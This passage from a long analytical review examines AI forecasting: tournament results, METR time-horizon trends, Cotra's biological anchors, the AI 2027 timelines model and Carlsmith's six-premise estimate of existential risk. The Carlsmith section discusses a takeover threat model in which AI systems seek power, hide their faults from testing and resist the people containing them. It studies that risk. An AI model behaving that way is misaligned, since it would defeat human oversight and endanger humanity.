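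Rewarding good forecasts about 2100 is hard, and nobody would be alive to collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. The institute instead offered prizes for accuracy on questions due in 2024 and 2030, and in some cases for predicting other participants' answers. Prizes for predicting others' answers can encourage participants to consider those views carefully, but they reward knowing the consensus even if it is wrong.

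According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 (an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years) and a 1% chance of human extinction. The median expert gave 20% and 6%. The experts were also more worried than the superforecasters about engineered pandemics. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) confirms that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

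*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
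| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives a rough idea of how much these results favour the experts. The product is about 0.2% for the experts and about 0.003% for the superforecasters, which is 65 times lower. If the four results were independent, someone who had trusted both groups equally about AI progress should now favour the experts at 65 to 1. They clearly aren't independent, because all four depended on language models improving faster than expected. If they count as only one surprise, the odds are about 3 to 1.

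Even 3 to 1 may be too high, because the experts were further off than the superforecasters about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts in both fields expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. The AI experts' accuracy may therefore be due as much to luck, because their field happened to move quickly, as to skill.

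Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were nearly equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and another that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or trends that continued. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but it didn't beat the trend rule either.

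The institute examined whether the people who were most accurate on short-range questions were more or less worried about extinction. The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of long-range risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A reader therefore can't use accuracy on the questions about 2024 to choose between 1% and 6%.

This doesn't show that the two figures are equally good, because a weak relationship between accuracy and worry could easily go undetected with only thirty-eight questions, many of them about whether anything would happen at all. More questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

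### Forecasts of AI since 2025

In 2025, and again in April and May 2026, the institute asked its monthly panel on AI how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale that puts electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. The average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among the experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among the superforecasters, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Nine months of AI progress moved the superforecasters slightly above the experts' 2025 average, whereas months of argument in the tournament had hardly changed their views.

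In the same survey, panellists predicted the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The research group METR measures such tasks by how long they take a skilled person. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert and the median superforecaster both expected about 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a result of 3 hours 6 minutes.

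The panel's median date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, was nonetheless 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. The definition was demanding, requiring a system to outperform nine in ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical work they do, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

Honest forecasters change their estimates when they get new evidence, so one upward revision doesn't prove bias. Repeated upward revisions are a sign of bias, because someone who can tell that the next piece of news will probably raise their estimate should raise it already.

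In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with events. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. When the leaders said something would happen in six months, it tended to take between six and eighteen.

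| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
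| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054 | Over 1,000 AI researchers, in December 2024 | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most about both tests, but he did not expect a score of 97% on FrontierMath until 2030. The researchers' median forecast was for a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. That forecast was less than two years old and was wrong by 28 years, which fits Armstrong and Sotala's warning that it is hard to predict when new ideas will arrive.

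Todd chose which forecasts to include, and some of his own were informal. He also found exceptions. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. His prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. Lifland and Kokotajlo helped write AI 2027, an unusually aggressive scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they reported that progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and they later raised that figure to 75%.

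Todd's explanation for part of his mistake is a reason to be wary of shrinkage. In early 2025 AI had been improving faster for about a year, and he didn't know whether this would last or whether progress would return to its older, slower rate. He often put his forecasts about halfway between the two. This was a reasonable way to handle the uncertainty, but the faster trend continued. Cotton-Barratt had warned that the truth may lie with one of two rival models rather than between them. Todd also thinks he misread the scale of the tests. A rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so low scores hid how fast AI was improving.

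### Errors that don't cancel

Averaging forecasts greatly reduces error if the forecasters make independent mistakes. Suppose a hundred people estimate a quantity, and each person's own error is typically 10. The average of their estimates is typically off by only 1. But if they also share an error of 5, because they read the same papers or trust the same trend, the average is typically off by about 5.1. Adding another thousand people would only reduce that to about 5.0.

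The tournament's medians may contain a shared error of this kind, which agreement among forecasters wouldn't reveal. We can't correct for it by shifting every forecast the same way, because past errors have gone in both directions. Most forecasters in the record were too optimistic about progress. Early AI researchers expected human-level AI too soon, Kahn and Wiener expected human hibernation, and the tournament's participants expected cheap green hydrogen. But AI forecasts since 2022 have mostly underestimated progress. Someone who studied only the failures up to 2012 might have added twenty years to every AI date, which would have made the recent errors worse.

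Underestimating the speed of AI progress also has a limited effect on an estimate of catastrophe. The toy model started with a 50% chance that somebody builds the technology this century, which gave a 1% risk of catastrophe. Raising that chance to 90% raises the risk to 1.8%, and certainty raises it to 2%. The larger uncertainty is in the chance of losing control and the chance that the damage spreads, and none of these studies scored a forecast of either. Faster progress might increase both by leaving less time to prepare, but the forecasters' scores don't test whether it does.

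Small errors in a growth rate compound over time. Suppose two forecasters agree on today's value of something that grows by 40% a year, but one knows the growth rate and the other thinks it is 30%. After two years the second forecaster's answer is too low by a factor of only 1.16, which could easily look like bad luck in a short tournament. After fifty years it is too low by a factor of about 40. Both forecasters also assume that the growth will continue, which a two-year test can't check. A good score for 2024 is therefore only weak evidence of accuracy about 2075, although a bad score is a reason to ignore a forecaster.

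### Which kind of unpredictability?

This record best supports the claim that distant technology is "virtually impossible to predict" when the claim is about the technology's date or design. Experts have disagreed by decades about when human-level AI will arrive, and thousands of hours of study did not prepare AI researchers for AI's success in mathematics. But "virtually impossible" is too strong. Asimov got about half of his predictions right, often fifty years ahead. *Futurism's Track Record* reports an impression, based on reading many old forecasts, that futurists have been fairly good at predicting what would become feasible, though often too optimistic about when.

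The same author thinks that futurists, like everybody else, have shown little ability to foresee long-term social consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor said much the same about Kokotajlo's 2021 description of the world in 2026. Nardo admires the forecasters' technical record but agrees with this criticism in *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026). Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots to turn into agents that write notes to themselves, but he also expected the internet to split into separate ideological networks and AI to change many people's political views. Nardo thinks politics will increasingly decide how AI turns out, and forecasters can't predict how voters will react to job losses by extending a trend line.

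The record gives much less support to the claim that nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Tetlock's specialists showed some skill at estimating rare events 25 years ahead, but they knew which countries had reactors and hostile neighbours, and they had seen other countries build the bomb. No study has shown whether anyone has similar skill with extinction, because the events haven't happened and the tournament found no relationship in either direction. A wide range is therefore reasonable, but poor estimates are not a reason to treat the catastrophe as unlikely, especially since forecasters have underestimated AI in recent years.

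The studies barely address whether acting now will help. They scored predictions of what would happen, while a government needs to know how passing a particular law would change the chance of a disaster. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. He lists conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, among the things researchers still need to test them on. These are harder to score because the condition is either met or not, so researchers can observe only one of the two outcomes being compared. Detecting a forecaster's habit of overestimating unlikely events takes hundreds of questions about such events. Cheap AI forecasters could at least answer that many, and the answers to many of those questions would be known within a year or two.

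## How models of when advanced AI will arrive have performed

Nobody can score a forecast of human-level AI until such AI exists, but if a model calculates the date from trends, people can check those trends within a few years. Three models of this kind have had a lot of influence since 2020. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" estimated when AI companies could afford the computation that human-level intelligence might require. The timelines model behind AI 2027 extrapolated the length of the tasks that AI can complete, using measurements by METR. The third is METR's own trend line, which many people now use as a forecast. All three give a date for some level of ability, but not the chance of a catastrophe afterwards.

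### Biological anchors

Forecasters had compared computers with brains long before Cotra. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used an estimate of the brain's computing power to predict human-level machines by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. The Uncertain Future's hardware input used a similar comparison. Cotra, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, asked how much computation it would take to train a human-level machine, which is far more than it takes to run one.

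GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Cotra made several guesses at what human-level AI would take. Some started from the human brain, and one started from all the computation that animals' nervous systems had done over the course of evolution. She combined the guesses into a weighted average and estimated how fast the industry was closing the gap:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in operations per dollar × growth in algorithmic efficiency

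The model includes algorithmic efficiency because a better training method achieves the same result with fewer operations. Its median date for advanced AI was in the early 2050s. By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median to 2040, and most current estimates are earlier than that.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, examines which of Cotra's inputs were wrong. She was close on spending and the price of computation, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. But she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and they became about three times as efficient each year. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

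The retrospective puts the gap to human-level AI at roughly twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. At a constant growth rate, closing it takes 12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth factor) years.

| Inputs | Yearly growth | Years needed | Date, from 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra's | 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| Cotra's, with actual algorithmic progress | 8.3-fold | 13 | 2033 |
| All actual | 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

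Cotra's own median was later than 2042 partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly once it became very large. Still, the table shows that most of the error came from one input.

She had warned readers that of the model's four main components, she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. Her main source was a paper on programs that classify images, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, so efficiency had grown about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress for human-level AI, because researchers can tune their methods directly to a narrow task like classifying images. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, so she had adjusted the figure in the wrong direction. Without her adjustment, the first row of the table would give 2038.

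The blogger nostalgebraist noticed the weakness at the time. He mainly complained that an elaborate model might depend on only one or two numbers. He thought the crucial one was Moore's law, and mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside.

Yudkowsky objected to the whole method. He distrusted the anchors and argued that if existing techniques would take until the 2050s, somebody would probably find a better one first. A model that follows a single route to AI gives too late a date if another route may be quicker. No such new technique had appeared by early 2026, but the existing ones improved so fast that he was right to expect an earlier date.

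### Did better data rescue the model?

Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model in 2023 by letting AI speed up the research that improves it, which made its median date ten years earlier. In 2025 John Crox put newer data into Davidson's model and reported in *Takeoff speeds update* that AI would be able to do all the economy's work by about 2030, rather than about 2040 as in the original. Astral Codex Ten regards this as encouraging for forecasters, because correcting a few inputs to a model of this type produces a date that now looks sensible.

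Crox's individual changes make this less encouraging. The measured growth rates moved the date only from 2040 to late 2034. He also changed a number that nobody can measure, the amount of computation needed to automate everything. Davidson had assumed that automating all tasks takes about a million times as much effective compute as automating 1% of them. Crox guessed that the AI of 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, and worked upwards from there. This reduced the requirement by nearly four orders of magnitude, which was enough on its own to move the date to 2032.

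Crox says his 2.5% is hard to base on evidence, and he considers anything from 1% to 10% plausible. With both changes, the model's estimate was late 2028. He then allowed for growth to slow and tried more cautious and more aggressive inputs, which gave dates from 2026 to 2035, with an average of 2030.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the retrospective, argues that the compute required for human-level AI was always the hard part of the problem, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. The first claim is right. Nobody can yet check the second directly, but an error in the requirement would matter. At Cotra's growth rate, an error of one order of magnitude moves the date by about two years, and her guesses spanned many orders of magnitude. The same error matters less if effective compute grows faster, moving the date by only one year at 10.7-fold annual growth.

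The model's range of dates was also too narrow. It gave less than a 10% chance of human-level AI arriving as early as today's median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, attributed this to Cotra's use of single values for inputs such as algorithmic progress. If she had used a distribution from 1.3-fold to 3-fold a year for that input, arrival in the early 2030s would have looked much less surprising.

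### The AI 2027 timelines model

Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and the forecasting company FutureSearch built a timelines model to accompany the April 2025 AI 2027 scenario. It estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do the work of an AI company's best programmer faster and more cheaply. One version of the model starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that an AI can complete with a given reliability. The forecasters guessed what time horizon a superhuman coder would need, then extrapolated the trend to estimate when AI would reach it. The simulation also accounts for AI speeding up research along the way.

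In one form of the extrapolation the horizon doubles at a steady rate. In another, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, then n doublings take

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

which can never exceed 10 × T, however large n is. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite within 45 months.

In June 2025 titotal argued in a long critique that this curve's assumed shape largely determined the answer. The next table starts from a horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025, roughly the best AI's horizon at 80% reliability.

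| Task length needed | Steady doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One working month | 42 months | 28 months |
| One working year | 58 months | 34 months |
| A hundred working years | 88 months | 39 months |

If doubling is steady, AI takes two and a half years longer to reach tasks of a hundred working years than tasks of one working year, but if doubling accelerates, it takes only about five months longer. The starting point also matters little under accelerating doubling. If the best AI of March 2025 had managed only one-second tasks, making it nine hundred times less capable, the curve would still have reached one working year in 41 months, nearly the same date as for the actual AI. The accelerating model's forecast therefore depends very little on the data.

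Lifland accepted some of titotal's corrections but defended the accelerating curve. He argued that people can work on a project of any length, so an AI that matches them in every way must have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. Later doublings may also be easier, because a two-month project needs few skills that a one-month project doesn't. These are good reasons to expect acceleration eventually, but they don't show that it had begun by 2025 or that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

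The measurements don't settle whether growth is steady or accelerating either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, for AI released up to March 2025, steady exponential growth fits much better than a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity at a fixed date. Gentler acceleration is harder to rule out. For May 2026, the table's steady curve gives a horizon of 2.2 hours and its accelerating curve gives 2.9 hours. METR's best result that month was 3 hours 6 minutes, but its margin of error is often a factor of two either way, so both curves fit. They reach a horizon of one working year two years apart.

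The accelerating line on AI 2027's published chart was steeper and has been less accurate. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, and a reader pointed out that the chart's line reached four hours by the end of 2025. By May 2026, METR had still not reported an 80% horizon of four hours.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model with a new one, whose forecast for the full automation of coding was about three years later. The date moved mainly because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before then. The old model's forecast had therefore depended heavily on two poorly measured inputs, the shape of the curve and how much AI would speed up research.

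### METR's time horizon

METR's measurements come from timing people and AI on the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version that METR used for most of 2026 had 228 of them. METR hired skilled professionals to attempt each one, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks too few people succeeded, or the times were otherwise unusable, so an expert estimated the length instead. Each AI then attempted each task several times. METR fitted a curve for the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

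P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon, because the chance is one half when t equals h. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. These figures describe how difficult a task the AI can handle, and it usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person.

Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. It has grown faster since 2023, and the larger set of tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lowered the estimated doubling time for that period from 165 days to 131. METR's latest update, from 20 November 2026, is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent AI such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete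 tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

To get a date from this trend, a forecaster has to decide what task length is enough. The table starts from 40 hours in November 2026.

| Length treated as enough | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One working month | mid-2027 | early 2028 |
| One working year | mid-2028 | early 2030 |
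| Ten working years | mid-2029 | early 2032 |

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, used the recent trend to estimate a median of three years until AGI. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending much of their computing budget on reinforcement learning. Growth had not slowed by November 2026.

Cotra, who now works at METR, has forecast the horizon itself. In January 2026 her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In March, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, she withdrew that forecast as much too low and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). A working week is at the top of her January range but well below her March guess. Her January forecast was too cautious, but it may turn out to be closer than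 her March guess. The comparison is rough, because METR has since added much longer tasks.

### How much the measurement can bear

The horizon of any one AI is very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Understanding AI quotes David Rein of METR as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Opus 4.6 could already do most of the hardest tasks, so METR had little left to test it on. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

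METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) identifies the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty. Leaving out METR's public tasks reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. The shape of the fitted curve also matters. When the analyst counted the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the extra successes made the curve steeper and it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

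*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human task times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 shifts the forecast date by only about four months. The date is much more sensitive to the growth rate and to the time horizon chosen as the threshold for advanced AI. The growth rate could be biased if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

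In October 2026 the statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian re-analysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They fitted a flexible curve instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a person, and their curve predicted the results of tasks they had held back better than METR's method did. They found that tasks taking a person between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

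Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. They found that a general score for each AI's ability, once rescaled, matches METR's horizons almost exactly. The chart may therefore record progress on these tasks well even where its hours can't be taken literally. But forecasters need the hours, because they have to decide what task length is enough, such as a working month or a working year. The data Nguyen and Fithian used stop at tasks of about 30 hours, and they see no reason why the relationship should stay the same for longer ones.

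Cotra doubts that very long tasks are a separate kind of task. Debugging a program for an hour is hard to divide among several people, but a project that takes a year usually consists of shorter pieces. If so, AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to manage projects of almost any size, with some AIs assigning the pieces to others. She thinks this probably won't work fully, because people working on a long project benefit from understanding the whole project. But if it mostly works, the requirements in the second and third rows of the table are too strict.

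Other evidence points to later dates. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check, and METR found that AI does worse on messier work. The November update included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies can train AI more easily because computers can check the answers.

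Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections of METR's trend with data from inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own research work and 41 times as long as Google's. For AI 2027's original curve, the ratios were over 110. A gap of 33 to 41 times is only about five doublings, or a year and a half at the recent rate. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October, which is a more serious problem for them. If that continues, the gap will keep widening and METR's trend will give dates that are much too early for real research. Four months of data from one company is limited evidence, but it comes from the kind of work forecasters care about.

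### Few models and little validation

In April 2026 the research organisation RAND published a review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Language models drafted most of its text under the direction of researchers. The review concludes that forecasters have no resolved AGI forecasts to check their calibration against, that the influential models have had little independent validation, and that forecasters use a narrow range of methods. It recommends that outsiders challenge the models' main assumptions and compare their predictions with events, as people already do with climate and economic models.

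Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. These methods are probably not independent, though Sarma and colleagues treat them as independent and therefore see the shared movement as a stronger signal. Davidson built on Cotra's model and Crox on Davidson's, while AI 2027 extrapolated METR's measurements. The people overlap too. Cotra works at METR, Jurkovic contributed to its November update, and Scott Alexander, who wrote the retrospective on Cotra's model, was a co-author of AI 2027. People who answer surveys or trade in prediction markets can read all of this work. If METR's tasks are unrepresentative, many of these forecasts will be wrong in the same direction.

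Forecasts also differ depending on how advanced AI is defined. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, although machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues add that rewording a question can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

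### Is a wrong model better than none?

In 2020, the main alternative to Cotra's model was to ask people what they thought. Even in 2022, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2060. Cotra's 2020 model had given an earlier date, and she had already moved her own estimate to 2040. If human-level AI arrives in the 2030s, the model's date will have been about twenty years too late, but closer than the typical expert's.

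Other people could also find and correct the error in Cotra's model, because she had published the growth rate for algorithms and its source. titotal could likewise show how AI 2027's curve behaved because the AI 2027 team had published its model, and the team later built a better one. The models have been less useful where their inputs can't be checked, such as the computation that human-level AI requires or the length of task that counts as enough.

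A model can still do harm if people rely on its answer and stop checking its inputs. A funder who read Cotra's result in 2020 as a reason to ignore AI until the 2040s would have been worse off than one who had never seen it. A more careful funder could have compared the model's assumed growth rates with actual growth every year. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year instead of the assumed 3.6-fold, after two years it is about nine times higher than expected. That was a good reason to bring the date forward without waiting to see when human-level AI would arrive.

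## Multiplying steps to reach a probability of AI catastrophe

An estimate of when advanced AI will arrive is only the first factor in an estimate of catastrophe. Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to estimate the others in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He split the question into six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied them. The result was about a 5% chance that by 2070 humanity will have permanently lost power to AI systems, with disastrous consequences for its future.

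Carlsmith is concerned with systems that outperform the best humans at something that brings real power, such as science, business strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. More power would usually help such a system reach its goal, whatever it is. Carlsmith fears that an APS system with the wrong goals would work against the people trying to contain the damage, which a leaking nuclear plant doesn't do.

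### Six premises

| Premise | Probability, given the premises above it | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
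| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for building APS systems is Carlsmith's own forecast, which draws on Open Philanthropy's research into arrival dates. He invites readers to use their own figure. Raising the 65% to 100% would increase the final probability only to 7.9%.

He puts the probability of strong incentives at 80% because planning and awareness seem useful for many tasks, though collections of specialised programs might be enough. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists carrying out complex plans without supervision among the things AI can already do, which makes 80% look cautious.

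Carlsmith is least sure whether safe systems will be much harder to build. He expects it to be very difficult to make a system that would never seek power in any situation, but a company only needs one that behaves well in the situations it actually encounters. Training hard against visible power-seeking might do much to achieve that. Testing should also expose many faults before release, unless the system hides them.

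If dangerous systems look attractive, he thinks somebody will probably use them, because companies and countries vary so much in caution. He gives only 65% to damage of a trillion dollars, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, because smaller accidents would probably come first and serve as warnings. Permanent loss of human control would require a failure to go much further than that, so he gives the next premise 40%. He gives the final premise 95%, but admits that he has thought little about it.

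As in the toy model, each estimate assumes that the earlier steps happened, so the 65% for a trillion dollars of damage applies to a world where dangerous systems are possible, profitable and attractive to use. Carlsmith's figures give only a 14% chance that those conditions hold and the damage follows. Multiplying the table's running totals instead of the conditional probabilities would count the same doubts repeatedly and give a probability of about 1 in 38,000.

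In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to above 10%. Small changes to the premises are enough to do this. Raising the two 65% premises to 75%, the 80% premise to 92% and the two 40% premises to 46% gives 10.4%. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He wants readers to treat the numbers as tentative, but he published them because he thought that writing "significant risk" instead would make his view less clear and harder to dispute.

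### Can a long chain make anything look unlikely?

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies out to about 1.6%. By the following March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that Trump would pass the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump won the nomination.

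Yudkowsky used this forecast to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone breaks an event into stages, multiplies their probabilities and gets a misleadingly small answer. He thinks people don't revise their beliefs enough when they imagine the earlier stages coming true, overlook other possible routes to the same result, and hesitate to give any stage a probability as high as 90%. Because of that hesitation, a doubter can make almost anything look unlikely by adding more stages.

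Failing to revise can matter enormously. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a candidate is truly popular, and that a popular candidate passes each stage with probability 90% and an unpopular one with probability 10%. Before the race, each stage looks like a coin toss, so a forecaster who treats the six as separate gets 1.6%. The correct answer is

0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%

Anyone who has passed four stages is almost certainly popular, and so has about an 81% chance of passing the last two.

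Silver's forecast is only one example, and unlikely things sometimes happen. Yudkowsky also called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work an egregious case of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out other routes to success because one was far likelier than the rest. He wanted to see more examples of how the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters used the method all the time.

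Nate Soares (2021) makes the same objection to Carlsmith's estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argues that anyone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the method.

Carlsmith anticipated this problem and included a version with only three premises. It also gives about 5%, but if extra steps greatly lowered the estimate, this version should have given a much higher figure than the six-premise one. This is a weak test, because he tried to make the two versions agree. Soares's figures are a better test. He got 77% from three premises and 69% from six, even though he was trying to avoid the fallacy. Adding steps therefore does seem to lower the estimate, but the difference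 of eight percentage points is a small part of the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%.

| Premise in the short version | Carlsmith | Soares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| APS systems are possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
| Dangerous ones take power from humanity, and this is an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
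| All three | 5% | 77% |

Soares's total is about 17 times as high as Carlsmith's, and the last premise accounts for a factor of nearly 5. Their difference on that premise comes more from what they expect to happen in the world than from how they do the arithmetic. Soares doubts that there will be many systems able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so he expects few useful warnings. He also thinks people would fail to make good use of them. He points out that Covid-19 cost roughly $10 trillion and governments still haven't banned research that makes viruses more dangerous.

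Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but he answered that much smaller disasters, at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, had changed how people treated nuclear power. If an AI killed 50 million people before anybody stopped it, he would expect research bans and even threats of war against countries that kept building such systems. The two men can't settle this by changing the number of steps, but the short version shows them where they disagree, which is what The Uncertain Future's builders hoped its inputs would do for Bob and Jane.

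### Routes that a chain leaves out

Carlsmith calls his total a lower bound, because AI could cause the same catastrophe without all six premises being true. Somebody might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive. A system that gained control slowly, through legal purchases and manipulation, might do far less visible damage than the trillion dollars specified in one premise. He would add a percentage point or two for cases like these.

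The largest omission could be in worlds where safe systems are not much harder to build than unsafe ones. Carlsmith's figures give a 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 31% chance that APS systems are possible, people want them, and this difficulty doesn't arise. His chain counts all of these worlds as safe, but a careless company might still build an unsafe system. Because his estimate covers only worlds where safe systems are much harder to build, we can add the probability of catastrophe in the omitted worlds to it without double counting.

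| Chance of catastrophe if safe systems are not much harder to build | Added by the second route | New total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 5.1% |
| 5% | 1.6 points | 6.7% |
| 20% | 6.2 points | 11.4% |
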